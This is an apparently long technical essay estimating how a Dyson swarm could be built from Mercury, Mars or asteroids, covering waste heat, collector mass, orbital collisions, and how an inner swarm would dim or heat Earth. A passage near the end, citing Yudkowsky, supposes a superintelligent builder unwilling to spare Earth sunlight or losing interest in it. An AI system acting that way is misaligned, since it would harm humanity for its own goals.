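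Sending the heat away with the launched rock is more promising. A kilogram that leaves 1,500 degrees hotter than it started carries away 0.75 megajoules, or about a megajoule if it also melts. Once in space, the rock can cool over a much larger area. Bradbury suggested launching molten rock in heat-resistant containers for this reason. If the machines on the ground wasted no more than about a megajoule per kilogram launched, the rock could in principle carry away all their waste heat, and the limits in the table would no longer apply.

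Since lifting each kilogram takes 9 megajoules, that means the whole chain has to be about 90% efficient. The required efficiency falls as the planet shrinks and its gravity weakens, and it averages about 84% over the whole job. At the start, heat from Bradbury's best receiver would use up the entire allowance, leaving none for digging or for the mass drivers, whose coils also get hot. The heat would also have to get into the rock very quickly, because at the schedule's peak the machines would be lowering Mercury's entire surface by over two kilometres a day.

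Radiators would help because the time needed is inversely proportional to the area that sheds heat. Bradbury imagined stalks of diamond-like material growing out of the ground, with coolant running up to panels at the top. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers orbital rings, moving bands around a planet that hold up structures above them. Panels with 400 times Mercury's surface area would cut the time needed at 1,000 K from 13,000 years to about 34. At 10 kg per square metre, they would weigh about a millionth as much as the planet, so Mercury could supply the material. The difficulties would be holding the panels thousands of kilometres above the ground, pumping more than 10^21 W of heat up to them, and leaving gaps for the power beams and the cargo. Shedding the full 10^24 W at the end of the schedule would take panels with tens of thousands of times Mercury's surface area.

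### Lifting the rock another way

Doing most of the work in space may be the way to lift rock with the least heat on the ground. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* proposes tossing the rock a few hundred metres up, where a heavy cup-shaped satellite passing at close to escape velocity catches it. The satellite slows as it accelerates the rock and carries it away. About half the energy the satellite loses turns into heat, but this heat is released in the satellite, far from the machines on the ground.

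Throwing a kilogram 300 metres up on Mercury takes about 1,100 joules, around eight thousand times less than launching it. Digging would then be the main source of heat on the ground. If, for illustration, all the work there gave off 10 kilojoules per kilogram, the whole planet could be removed in about 75 years with its surface at 1,000 K.

Each kilogram of rock, however, would hit the cup with 9 megajoules of energy, enough to boil iron. The cup would need to weigh about 18 times as much as its catch to warm by no more than 1,000 degrees, and it would have to cool and regain its speed before the next pass. Nobody has worked out how to keep it from breaking apart, or how to fit so many low passes over one small planet. Still, the scheme is hard to dismiss, because space has room for as many radiators as the builders want.

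Spinning the planet apart with light does much worse. Light shining on one edge of Mercury would gradually turn it faster, until rock flew off the equator. The essay estimates that this would take about 11 years with the Sun's entire output. But light gives little push for its energy, so even with the equator at orbital speed, about 3 km/s, only one part in 100,000 of the light's energy would go into turning the planet. If the surface absorbed the rest and had to stay at 1,000 K, the spin-up would take about a billion years. If mirrors covered the planet and reflected 99.9% of the light, it would still take hundreds of thousands of years.

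Dyson's magnetic method, which Freitas describes, avoids most of this waste because the orbiting generators push on the planet directly. Spinning Mercury fast enough to make its equator weightless would take about 5 × 10^29 joules, a bit under a third of its binding energy. The currents would heat the planet somewhat, and the builders would still need to catch the material that flew off.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* describes two cruder ideas for keeping machines off the surface when it is hottest. One is to blast rock into space with antimatter, wait for the glowing ground to cool, and return to set the next charge. A molten surface sheds heat quickly, so this could match the lower rows of the table, but the builders would first have to make the antimatter, which takes at least as much energy as the blasts release. The other is to crash the dwarf planet Ceres into Mercury.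 Arriving at a typical 16 km/s, Ceres would deliver about 7% of Mercury's binding energy, but much of that would heat the rock that the builders want to keep cool.

### Taking less of the planet

All these replies accept that the whole of Mercury has to go. That requirement came from dividing the planet's mass by the area of the sphere, and a builder who makes lighter collectors can stop long before the planet runs out. If the builder removes a fraction α of Mercury from the outside in, the energy needed falls to

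1 − (1 − α)^(5/3)

of the binding energy, or about 5α/3 when α is small. Waste heat falls in the same proportion.

Since the paper, Sandberg has come to prefer statites, foil collectors held up by light pressure. They need so much less material that he would leave Mercury alone and use only the largest asteroids, where mining at many separate sites would also make it easier to get rid of heat. He considers heat a real problem that could slow concentrated mining, but he worries more about scheduling, such as how many of each machine to build and when.

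The savings are large even if the material comes from Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg expected to use an iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which weighs about 8 grams per square metre. If half the rock were unusable, a full sphere of this film would take 0.2% of the planet. Getting that much off Mercury would take about 45 years, compared with 13,000 for the whole planet, if the ground were at 1,000 K and the waste heat equalled the lifting energy. At 1.5 grams per square metre, the maximum for a mirror statite, it would take less than nine years.

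Lighter collectors also speed up the loop, since each load of rock makes more of them. In the strict version with the heat limit included, the swarm takes about 62 years to complete with the iron film and about 24 with the lighter mirror. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the struts and heat engines, which could easily weigh more than the film.

A complete swarm within a few decades of the first automated mine is therefore still physically plausible, if the collectors are thin and the machines can reproduce as fast as the paper assumes. Such a swarm could collect nearly all the Sun's light with more than 99% of Mercury still in place. Removing the whole planet in 31 years is much more doubtful. With launchers on the ground and no large radiators, it would take centuries at least, and probably millennia, unless the machinery were very efficient and the cargo carried away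 most of the machinery's heat. Catching the rock from orbit might cut this to decades, but that idea is only a sketch so far.

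## Building a swarm from Mars, asteroids or thinner film

The share of a planet that a swarm uses up depends on how much sunlight the builder wants and how heavy the collectors are, and proposals differ enormously in both.

### A small swarm around Mars

Smith set out to match humanity's energy use in 2019, about 18.5 trillion watts, with mirrors built on Mars. The mirrors would orbit Mars rather than the Sun, so this is not a Dyson swarm in the usual sense. Each would be a dish 20 metres across that folds for launch. It would focus sunlight onto a smaller mirror, which would send a narrow beam down to a station on Mars. Solar cells or heat engines at the station would turn about 21% of the light into electricity, and transmitters would beam the power to satellites around Earth.

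Mercury gets about 15 times as much sunlight as Mars, but Mars is easier to reach and work on. Entering orbit around Mercury requires a 12.6 km/s change in speed, compared with 2.8 km/s for Mars, where the thin air also helps spacecraft slow down to land. Daytime temperatures on Mercury reach about 450 °C. Iron makes up 14% of the Martian crust but only 1% of Mercury's, because most of Mercury's iron is in its core.

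Smith chose mirrors over solar cells because silicon cells would be hard to make on Mars, where boron and phosphorus are scarce. But each 290 kg collector includes about 200 kg of control equipment, and its electronics would need silicon chips, which are harder to make than solar cells. The mirror itself weighs only 89 kg. (The stated thickness of 5 cm must be a slip for 0.05 mm, since a dish 5 cm thick would weigh over 80 tonnes.)

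An electromagnetic accelerator 10 km long, drawing 871 megawatts, would launch the collectors into an orbit 55 km up. That is too low, because even Mars's thin air would bring down such a wide, light object before it completed an orbit. At 300 km the mirrors could stay up, but their beams would spread over about 30 times as much ground.

At best, 2.77% of the light that hits the mirrors would reach Earth as usable power. The abstract wrongly gives this as a share of the Sun's whole output. At that efficiency, Smith's swarm would need 5.5 billion collectors with a total area of 1.7 million square kilometres, about the size of Alaska. They would intercept roughly two trillionths of the Sun's light. Smith overestimates the number of collectors by placing Mars too far from the Sun, but underestimates it by ignoring the half of each orbit that the mirrors spend in shadow. Correcting both errors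 gives about 7 billion collectors.

Launch capacity limits how fast the swarm can be built. One accelerator firing every five seconds would take about 870 years to launch 5.5 billion collectors, so Smith adds another accelerator each year. If 90% of the power stays on Mars to build more equipment, the swarm reaches its target in 47 years, or about 50 including the initial set-up. Construction was to begin by 2040, and the swarm was to supply Earth by 2090. The plan was based on a large spacecraft landing on Mars in 2024, which didn't happen.

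Together, the 5.5 billion collectors would weigh 1.6 billion tonnes, a little less than the steel the world makes in a year. Mars would lose a few trillionths of its mass.

### Factories that grow

In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) aims for about 3 × 10^24 W, just under 1% of the Sun's output, and a population of 10^16 people. The plan starts with a factory that uses local rock to make nearly everything it needs to expand. The first, on the Moon and controlled from Earth, would produce hydrogen fuel for flights to Mercury and elsewhere. On Mercury, concentrated sunlight would drive heat engines, and a factory would smelt iron using the planet's graphite.

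These factories would need help to copy themselves. Astronauts would run the ones away from the Moon, and Earth would at first supply the most complicated parts. Shubov thinks fully automatic factories might not be possible until a civilization already spans the solar system.

After 10 to 12 doublings, the colony would have several million tonnes of machinery and structures. Another 15 to 18 would bring it to a trillion tonnes and a billion people, and a final 30 to 33 would bring it to 10^22 kg. The total is 55 to 63 doublings, though the abstract gives about 50. At one doubling a year, this would take around 60 years, but the workforce would also have to nearly double each time. Growing from a billion people to 10^16 takes 23 doublings, which would last more than 450 years even at one every 20 years, faster than the world's population has ever grown. Only much fuller automation would remove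 this limit.

The finished swarm would have 3% of Mercury's mass, or about four times the mass of the asteroid belt. This estimate looks too low because it allows about 3 kg per kilowatt of electricity, including homes, whereas Shubov puts a potassium-vapour turbine alone at 4 to 5 kg per kilowatt. The radiators that cool the turbine add at least another 6 kg per kilowatt.

### The least a complete swarm could weigh

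An engine's weight depends on how much power it handles, however thin the mirrors that feed it. A collector that only has to catch or redirect light can be far lighter. Over a whole sphere at Mercury's distance, Armstrong and Sandberg's iron film, a thousandth of a millimetre thick, would weigh

10^-6 m × 7,870 kg/m³ × (4.21 × 10^22 m²) ≈ 3.3 × 10^20 kg

The film needs struts or a slow spin to keep it flat, as well as steering gear. If this extra equipment weighed twice as much as the film, the total would be about 10^21 kg, less than half the asteroid belt's mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kg. The factor of two is an assumption, since nobody has designed such a collector in detail.

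The table compares complete spheres at Mercury's distance from the Sun. The figures for solar cells and heat engines use Shubov's weights for existing or tested equipment.

| Collector | Weight per square metre | Total mass (kg) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black film at the light-pressure limit | 0.8 g | 3 × 10^19 | 1% of the asteroid belt |
| Iron film | 8 g | 3 × 10^20 | 14% of the belt |
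| Iron film with struts and equipment | 24 g | 1 × 10^21 | 40% of the belt |
| Light commercial solar cells | 350 g | 1.5 × 10^22 | Six asteroid belts, or 4% of Mercury |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's allowance | 3.92 kg | 1.7 × 10^23 | Half of Mercury |
| Heat engines with radiators | 13 kg | 5 × 10^23 | 1.7 times Mercury |

The mass in the first row is roughly the minimum at this distance, since sunlight would blow lighter black film away. A sphere closer to the Sun would need less material. At 0.1 AU, a sphere of the same black film would weigh about 2 × 10^18 kg, less than a thousandth of the asteroid belt's mass, but it would be hotter than 1,200 K.

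The last row shows that a complete swarm could still use up a planet if it turned all its light into electricity with today's engines. Solar cells have more room to improve than those engines, because the layer that converts light into electricity can be about as thin as the iron film. A builder who can make cells this thin does not need a large planet.

Aluminium is a better choice than iron for a film made from Mercury. The planet's crust is 1% iron, so the whole crust holds only about a quarter of what an iron film needs, and the rest lies much deeper. Aluminium makes up 7% of the crust and is about a third as dense as iron, so a film of the same thickness would require mining only about 0.5% of the planet. In the asteroid belt, iron makes up roughly a fifth of the common carbon-rich rock, and an iron film would use about two-thirds of the belt's iron. Glass or plastic with a very thin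 metal coating would need far less metal.

### Mining asteroids

Lifting material off a small body takes little energy. A kilogram needs about 0.13 megajoules to escape from Ceres, the largest asteroid, and 9 from Mercury. Waste heat also limits the speed of dismantling less, because a small body has more surface to radiate heat for each joule needed to take it apart. If each body's surface were at 1,000 K and the work produced as much waste heat as lifting energy, Ceres would take about 15 years to dismantle and Mercury about 13,000. A typical asteroid 100 km across could shed the heat in about three years at 300 K.

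Refining material would produce much more heat than lifting it. Shubov cites 80 megajoules per kilogram for a crude way of making aluminium, about 600 times the energy needed to lift a kilogram off Ceres. But where gravity is weak, it takes little energy to send raw rock to factories in open space, where there is room for large radiators.

The asteroid belt's weak sunlight is less of an obstacle than it seems. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* puts it at about a hundredth as strong as at Mercury, though in the middle of the belt it is closer to a fiftieth. The essay suggests that an asteroid with a hundredth of Mercury's radius would be small enough to make up for this, but even Ceres is, because lifting its material takes about a seventieth of the energy needed on Mercury. Lower gravity doesn't reduce the energy needed for refining, but thin collectors can generate that energy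 quickly. If refining takes 80 megajoules per kilogram and a collector weighs 24 grams per square metre, one in the belt that turned a third of its light into power would generate its refining energy in about nine hours.

The finished swarm would still have to sit much closer to the Sun, because a complete sphere of iron film in the middle of the asteroid belt would need almost 50 times as much material as one at Mercury's distance, or about seven times the mass of the belt. The essay suggests moving the collectors inward by using them as solar sails. Sunlight can slow a tilted mirror in its orbit, making it spiral toward the Sun. Bare iron film would take about three years to reach Mercury's distance, and film with the assumed struts and equipment would take about nine.

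Saving material therefore has a consequence for Earth, since a swarm near Mercury would stand between Earth and the Sun.

The asteroids are far apart, so each mine would need its own machinery, power supply and transport. This matters less for a thin swarm, since the four largest asteroids hold about 60% of the belt's mass. Using the rest would require mines on a great many smaller asteroids.

### Turning rock into machines

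The harder problem may be what to do with the rock. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) is about machines that copy themselves in other star systems, but most of its objections also apply to asteroids in our solar system.

Before smelting, a refinery has to separate useful minerals from the rest. On Earth this relies on gravity, water or air, for example to make heavy grains sink or light ones float. Magnets and electric charge might work in space, but nobody has shown this on an industrial scale, and both are less effective on fine dust that clings together.

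Smelting requires furnaces lined with heat-resistant material, and carbon or hydrogen to remove oxygen from the ore. Making the lining takes a hot furnace, which also needs a lining. A factory in space would also have to recycle its gases and water. Marinko knows of no study that works through this start-up problem one process at a time.

A NASA study from 1980 assumed that a self-copying factory could make 90% to 96% of its own components and get the rest from Earth. Marinko points out that the rest include the hardest things to make, such as computer chips, precision bearings and sensors. Even wire insulation is difficult, because on Earth it is nearly always plastic made from oil or gas.

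Shipments from Earth could fill these gaps for a small colony, but not for a complete swarm. Even a millionth of a 10^21 kg swarm would be a trillion tonnes of cargo. The factories would have to make practically everything themselves long before the swarm was finished.

Readers who replied to Marinko noted that some asteroids contain nickel-iron that is already metallic, that carbon-rich ones could supply plastics, and that spinning a refinery could substitute for gravity. These are reasonable answers to parts of the problem, but none deals with chips. Mars and Mercury have gravity, which is a reason to start on a planet even if asteroids later supply most of the material. The objections make it risky to assume a short doubling time before anyone has built a self-expanding factory, though they don't show that such factories are impossible.

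### Keeping the collectors apart

A finished swarm would need constant steering. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated how soon collectors would crash if they were left in random orbits. The average wait before a given collector is hit is roughly

orbital period / (2π × covering fraction)

so a denser swarm has less time. For a complete swarm at 1 AU the wait is about two months, but the whole swarm would be gone in about two days. Among so many collectors, some crash almost immediately, at speeds around 30 km/s. Their fragments gouge larger pieces out of other collectors, and some of those pieces are big enough to shatter whole collectors. At Mercury's distance, where everything moves faster, the same formulas give about six hours. They assume collectors about as strong as today's satellites, so very thin film might break up differently.

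The formula also applies to mirrors orbiting a planet. Smith's mirrors would cover more than 1% of the sphere they orbit on, so if their orbits were random, each would be hit by another in less than a day.

To keep tilted orbits from crossing, Lacki suggests giving each ring of collectors its own distance from the Sun and changing the tilt gradually from one ring to the next. Neighbouring rings would then move almost side by side, so any early collisions would be slow. But even slow collisions can knock collectors into new orbits, and over time the rings would spread into one another.

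The planets would disturb even a well-ordered swarm. Jupiter's gravity would stretch steeply tilted circular orbits into long ellipses that cross the other orbits. Lacki estimates that planets like Jupiter and Saturn would destabilize a swarm within a few million years at most, and Centauri Dreams gives several hundred thousand years for Jupiter alone. A sparse set of objects 100 AU from the Sun might last for billions of years, but it would collect very little power.

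Thin collectors could fail much sooner because sunlight pushes them easily. If a collector with a mass of 24 grams per square metre lost control of its tilt, by Lacki's formula light pressure could substantially change its orbit in as few as five trips around the Sun, or a little over a year at Mercury's distance. The same push lets a working collector steer without fuel. A maintained swarm could therefore last as long as its control systems and repair machines did.

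Collectors that failed would end up as dust. Thick collectors would block more sunlight for a while as dust than they did when whole, because breaking them up exposes the material inside. Sunlight would then push the finest grains out of the solar system, and some of the dust from a swarm near Mercury would pass Earth on the way.

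## A swarm inside Earth's orbit: how much shade, and what a gap for Earth would cost

Most designs put the collectors well inside Earth's orbit, usually at about Mercury's distance, so sunlight heading for Earth would have to pass them. If the collectors are spread evenly over a sphere around the Sun, Earth loses a share of its direct sunlight equal to the fraction of the sphere they cover. A swarm covering 1% of the sphere would dim the Sun by 1%, though no single collector would be large enough to notice.

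An early swarm might not be spread so evenly. Tilting a collector's orbit takes far more energy than lifting it off Mercury, so the first collectors would probably form a belt around Mercury's orbital plane, which is tilted 7° from Earth's. Earth passes through that plane twice a year, in May and November. A solid belt covering 1% of the sphere would hide part or all of the Sun for about 17 days at each crossing and none of it for the other eleven months or so. Earth would lose roughly 5% of its yearly sunlight. A solid belt reaching 7.4° to either side of the plane would hide the Sun all year while covering only 13% of the sphere.

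### When the light would go

Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for dismantling Mercury takes 31 years. If the swarm's shade grew in proportion to the mass removed, Earth's sunlight would hardly change until about year 28, and Earth would lose nearly all of it in the next three years.

The five-year processing time would delay the shade. In the stricter, 40-year version of the schedule, an evenly spread swarm would dim the Sun as follows.

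| Year | Direct sunlight lost |
|---|---|
| 35 | 0.4% |
| 36 | 1% |
| 37 | 3% |
| 38 | 7% |
| 39 | 19% |
| 40 | 67% |
| 40.2 | 100% |

Mercury would be completely dismantled before Earth lost 1% of its sunlight. The heat limit on Mercury would lengthen this timetable, but any swarm that keeps doubling would still add most of its shade in the last few doublings.

### How cold it would get without the swarm's heat

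Suppose for now that none of the swarm's waste heat reaches Earth to make up for the missing sunlight. This would be roughly true if the collectors sent their energy somewhere else.

Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, so a 1% cut removes 2.4. Lange and Quaas (2025), in *Adjustments to an abrupt solar forcing in the CMIP6 abrupt-solm4p experiment*, examined four climate models in which sunlight suddenly drops by 4%. Fast changes offset about 35% of the initial loss, mostly because the atmosphere and land surface cooled and radiated less heat to space. If the same share applies to a 1% cut, the lasting deficit is about 1.6 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by around 3 °C. At the same ratio, losing 1% of sunlight should eventually cool it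 by a little over 1 °C, enough to undo most of the warming since the industrial revolution.

The same arithmetic gives about 12 °C of cooling for a 10% cut in sunlight, roughly twice the cooling of the last ice age. But the estimate becomes unreliable well before a 10% cut, because ice reflects sunlight. As the ice spreads, the planet absorbs less sunlight, cools further and grows more ice. Past some threshold, this continues until the whole ocean freezes, a state called snowball Earth.

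Models disagree about where the threshold lies:

- Chung, Yang and Vecchi (2025), in *Runaway Cooling From Large Solar Reductions Modulated by Ocean Overturning Circulation*, compared two models under cuts of up to 6%. Under the strongest cuts, ice in one model reached the tropics within a few centuries. In the other it never did, even in runs nearly twice as long, because a new current in the Pacific carried heat north and melted the ice from below.
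- Obase, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth*, found no snowball within 2,000 years of a 4% cut, although the ice was still creeping outward. A 6% cut froze the ocean after about 1,330 years and a 9% cut after 430.
- Voigt and Marotzke (2009), in *The transition from the present-day climate to a modern Snowball Earth*, put the threshold somewhere between a 6% and a 9% cut.

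In the earlier studies that Obase and colleagues review, Earth froze only when sunlight was cut by 8% to 10.5%. A lasting 10% loss is therefore close to the threshold in the most resistant models and past it in the others. Obase and colleagues suspect that their own model freezes more easily because its cold snow is so reflective. Once frozen, the tropics in their model average about −33 °C.

Plants would tolerate the dimmer light better than the cold. In trials under shade cloth, netting and solar panels, most temperate crops tolerate up to about 15% less light, and their yields fall by a smaller percentage than the light does. One reason is that leaves in full sun often get more light than they can use. The effect of losing 1% of sunlight would be hard to detect in a harvest. At a 10% loss, the dimmer light itself would still reduce yields only moderately, but frost and shorter growing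 seasons would push farming toward the equator and eventually end it.

These slow responses matter only if the builder stops at a partial swarm. On the 40-year timetable, the swarm goes from 10% to complete in less than two years, far too fast for the ocean to adjust. Marotzke and Botzet (2007), in *Present-day and ice-covered equilibrium states in a comprehensive climate model*, simulated a similar case by abruptly cutting sunlight to a ten-thousandth of its present strength. Within about five years, nearly all land averaged −20 °C or colder. The ocean froze more slowly because sinking cold water brought warmer water to the surface. Much of the tropical ocean stayed open until about year 10, but ice covered everything by year 15, and land temperatures then fell below −100 °C.

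They also tested whether restoring sunlight would thaw the planet. When they restored full sunlight after 12 years, with a third of the ocean still free of ice, nearly all the ice melted within 25 years. When they began restoring it after 19 years, the planet stayed frozen because the ice reflected too much of the returning light. Raising carbon dioxide to ten times its 1990 level did not thaw it, but raising it to a hundred times did. If the model is right, a builder who blacked out Earth without replacing the heat would have somewhere between 12 and 19 years to start restoring the sunlight.

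### Infrared in place of sunlight

A complete inner swarm would not necessarily freeze Earth in this way, because the Sun's power still has to escape as waste heat. If the swarm absorbs all of that power and radiates it evenly in every direction, exactly as much energy reaches Earth's distance as before.

At Mercury's distance each square metre of the sphere absorbs 9,090 W. It must shed the same amount outward, so a black outer surface settles at

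T = (9,090 / 5.67 × 10^-8)^(1/4) ≈ 630 K

or about 360 °C. By the time this heat has spread out to 1 AU, its intensity is

9,090 W/m² × (0.387)² ≈ 1,361 W/m²

which is the strength of sunlight at Earth today. The difference is in the wavelength. Surfaces at 630 K radiate most strongly near 4.6 micrometres, and less than a ten-billionth of their output is visible light. In place of the Sun there would be a disc about 45° across, black to the eye and as warming as the noon Sun. Photosynthesis would stop, apart from whatever people kept going under lamps.

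How warm the ground would be is harder to work out. A perfectly black planet bathed in 1,361 W/m², with the heat shared evenly over its surface, would average

T = (1,361 / (4 × 5.67 × 10^-8))^(1/4) ≈ 278 K

or 5 °C, compared with about 15 °C at Earth's surface now. Earth is much closer to black in the infrared than in visible light. It reflects about 30% of sunlight, but clouds, water and even snow absorb most infrared at these wavelengths. Spreading ice would therefore do little to make the planet colder, and the feedback behind a snowball would mostly disappear.

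However, water vapour and carbon dioxide would absorb much of the incoming heat high in the atmosphere. Today's greenhouse effect depends on sunlight passing through the air and warming the ground, whose heat then does not easily escape. Earth would go dark under the swarm, but it would not necessarily freeze. The surface might stay near 5 °C if most of the swarm's heat never reached the ground, and could become much hotter than it is now if a good part of it did.

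By the same reasoning, a partial swarm could even warm Earth. A swarm that covers 10% of the sphere and radiates evenly would remove 136 W/m² of sunlight, of which Earth would have absorbed about 95, and return 136 W/m² of infrared, of which Earth might absorb 125 or more. Averaged over the globe, that is a gain of roughly 8 W/m², about twice the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. The real effect would be smaller, because heat that stays high in the air warms the ground less. Still, the cooling figures above apply only to a swarm whose heat misses Earth.

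### Sending the heat elsewhere

How much of the heat reaches Earth depends on what the collectors do with the energy. In Wright's energy balance, the power a swarm absorbs can leave either as waste heat or in an ordered form such as laser or radio beams. If Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors beamed their usable third of the power far from Earth, the remaining two-thirds would still deliver about 907 W/m² to the planet. Earth absorbs about 950 of the 1,361 W/m² of sunlight it receives today, so its energy budget would be only slightly smaller than it is now.

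A more efficient swarm would leave Earth with much less energy. Wright's formula puts the upper limit on efficiency at 97% for a swarm at 1 AU and about 95% for one at Mercury's distance with collectors at around 300 K. With the swarm at Mercury's distance, Earth would get about 70 W/m², enough to keep a black planet at −140 °C, and would freeze much as it does in Marotzke and Botzet's model. This assumes that the beamed energy leaves the area. If the builder uses it to run factories or computers nearby, it turns into heat, some of which reaches Earth.

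A builder could also aim waste heat, within limits, by giving each radiator a mirrored side facing Earth so that it sheds its heat in other directions. A radiator of the same area runs hotter if it emits in fewer directions, but the increase is modest. Blocking half of all directions raises its temperature from 630 K to about 750 K, and blocking only the narrow strip of sky where Earth can appear raises it far less. So the builder could deprive Earth of heat as well as light without giving up much. It could also keep the planet warm, or overheat it by accident, since a billionth of the Sun's output is more than twice the sunlight Earth receives.

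### The size of a gap

To keep Earth lit, the builder could leave a gap in the swarm. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, estimates that the swarm would lose 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, the share that falls on Earth. He compares this to $77 out of a $170 billion fortune. Even if the estimate is right, the builder might not be willing to give up that light.

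The figure is correct for the energy that Earth uses, but the gap has to be much larger. If the Sun were a point, the light bound for Earth would pass through a circle about 2,500 km in radius at Mercury's distance. A gap of that size would cover 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sphere.

But the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and each spot on Earth gets light from the Sun's whole disc. Through a gap 2,500 km in radius, a person on Earth would see only a thirty-thousandth of that disc. Earth would get about a dozen times as much light as a full Moon gives, which is too little to grow wheat.

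For full daylight, the gap must let through every straight line from any point on the Sun's disc to any point on Earth's. Together those lines fill a tapering tube that is as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. Mercury's distance is 38.7% of the way along, where the tube's radius is

695,700 km × (1 − 0.387) + 6,378 km × 0.387 ≈ 429,000 km

That is a little more than the distance from Earth to the Moon. The share of the sphere inside this circle is

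(429,000 km / (2 × 57,900,000 km))² ≈ 1.4 × 10^-5

This gap has to follow Earth around the Sun, unless the swarm leaves a permanently empty band all the way round, wide enough for the tube wherever Earth is. A band that reaches a height h on either side of Earth's orbital plane takes up h/R of a sphere of radius R, so this one would take up 429,000 / 57,900,000, or about 0.74%.

| Gap at Mercury's distance | Share of the sphere | Light passing through (W) |
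|---|---|---|
| Moving gap, Sun as a point | 4.5 × 10^-10 | 1.7 × 10^17 |
| Moving gap, real Sun | 1.4 × 10^-5 | 5.3 × 10^21 |
| Fixed band, Sun as a point | 4.3 × 10^-5 | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| Fixed band, real Sun | 0.74% | 2.8 × 10^24 |

If the Sun's output were a $170 billion fortune, as in Yudkowsky's comparison, the moving gap would cost about $2.3 million instead of $77, and the fixed band about $1.3 billion. A moving gap would also keep the Moon lit, though moonlight would fade by about a fifth near first and last quarter, when the Moon is farthest from the line between Earth and the Sun.

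The share of the sphere that must stay open for Earth depends strongly on the swarm's distance from the Sun. At 0.1 AU, where a swarm needs the least material, the tube of sunlight that reaches Earth is almost as wide as the Sun. A gap that moves with Earth takes up 0.04% of the sphere there, and a fixed band takes up about 4%. At 0.9 AU, the moving gap takes up less than a ten-millionth of the sphere.

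### Catching the light that misses Earth

Only one part in 30,000 of the light that passes through the moving gap hits Earth. At each point in the gap, only light from the small patch of the Sun's disc that lines up with Earth reaches the planet, and the rest passes to one side. By the time the light reaches Earth's distance, it has spread over a circle about 2.2 million km in radius, with Earth at the center.

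Collectors farther out could therefore take nearly all of it without dimming Earth. Some could sit slightly closer to the Sun than Earth is, around a much smaller hole. The tube narrows to about 13,000 km in radius, roughly twice Earth's, 99% of the way from the Sun to Earth. Others could sit beyond Earth, where they can't shade it. With both groups in place, the energy permanently lost falls back almost to Yudkowsky's 4.5 × 10^-10.

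Collecting the leftover light takes a fair amount of hardware. The light is spread over such a wide circle that it averages about 340 W/m², so each watt needs about 27 times as much collector area as in the main swarm. The outer collectors would also have to keep pace with Earth, probably by using light pressure to steer, and send their waste heat away from Earth. Even so, their total area would be less than a two-thousandth of the main swarm's. A builder could also leave them out and lose one part in 73,000 of its power.

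### Keeping the gap clear

Collectors in ordinary orbits cannot leave a fixed band clear along Earth's orbital plane, although a fixed band sounds simpler than a gap that moves. The plane of every free orbit passes through the Sun's centre, and so does Earth's orbital plane. Two planes that share a point also share a line, so however its orbit is tilted, each collector either crosses Earth's plane twice per orbit or stays in it all the time.

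A fixed band therefore needs statites, or at least collectors light enough for the pressure of sunlight to keep their whole path on one side of the plane. The heaviest mirror Armstrong and Sandberg allow would be about 2,600 times too heavy to hover.

If the collectors orbit the Sun, the gap has to move with Earth, and the builder has to keep collectors out of it. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the gap moves at about 11.5 km/s, while the collectors move at 48 km/s. A collector on a steeply tilted orbit that met the gap would cross it in at most five hours. Averaged over the whole swarm, a collector would spend about seven minutes a year in the gap.

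The builder could avoid blocking Earth's sunlight by timing the collectors' orbits. A collector at about 0.397 AU goes round the Sun exactly four times a year, so it repeats the same path relative to Earth every year. The builder could leave empty the slots that pass through the gap, which are about 2% of the slots on steeply tilted orbits. This wastes a lot of space, because a slot where a collector would block the light for only a few hours stays empty all year. The orbits would also cross if the whole swarm were at exactly one distance from the Sun.

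Turning the collectors edge-on loses less power. A thin mirror seen from the side blocks almost no light, and the swarm loses only the power the mirror would have collected in those few hours. Across the whole swarm, that loss is 1.4 × 10^-5 of the total power, the same fraction as for the gap itself. Heavier parts, such as struts and heat engines, would still block a little light.

Both methods depend on the collectors staying under control. A dead collector would drift through the gap facing any direction, and if dead collectors covered 1% of the sphere, Earth would lose about 1% of its light. If the builder lost interest in Earth and stopped steering the collectors, the gap would fill without anyone deciding to close it.

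Even if the gap were perfectly clear, infrared from the swarm would heat Earth. Earth would get its usual 1,361 W/m² of sunlight through the gap, and a swarm that absorbed the rest of the Sun's light and radiated evenly would add nearly another 1,361 W/m² of infrared. Earth now radiates to space like a black surface at about −18 °C, and the greenhouse effect keeps the ground about 33 degrees warmer. The added infrared would raise the radiating temperature to about 40 °C. To limit the extra heat to what a doubling of carbon dioxide adds, the builder would have to keep about 99% of that infrared from reaching Earth.

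## A swarm outside Earth's orbit: sunlight kept, Earth heated

Collectors beyond Earth's orbit, like those Dyson described, can't shade the planet, but they can heat it. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) concludes that a sphere of solar cells would have to be larger than Earth's orbit for life on Earth to persist and for the cells to stay cool enough to work. Even then, Earth would warm, and people would need some way to control its temperature.

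Ian Marius Peters researches solar cells at Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany. He told pv magazine that he began the work out of curiosity, after finding nothing in the scientific literature about building a Dyson sphere from solar panels. He said a project on this scale is "absurd and comical" for now.

### Running solar cells around the Sun

Peters uses an energy balance. In a steady state, the energy a panel absorbs must equal the heat it radiates plus any electricity it sends away. This balance sets the panel's temperature, which limits how much of the light it can convert.

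A solar cell absorbs only photons above a certain energy, called its band gap, and the rest pass through. Each absorbed photon yields at most the band gap's worth of electricity, and any excess energy turns into heat. A cell with a small gap therefore loses much of each photon's energy as heat, while one with a large gap lets most photons through. Peters found the best compromise at about 1.3 electronvolts, which means absorbing light with wavelengths shorter than about 0.95 micrometres. Silicon's gap is slightly smaller, at 1.1 electronvolts.

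At 1 AU the sphere would be at about 400 K, and its solar cells could convert at most 25% of the light. The limit for a simple cell at room temperature is about a third. Hot cells convert less because their voltage drops.

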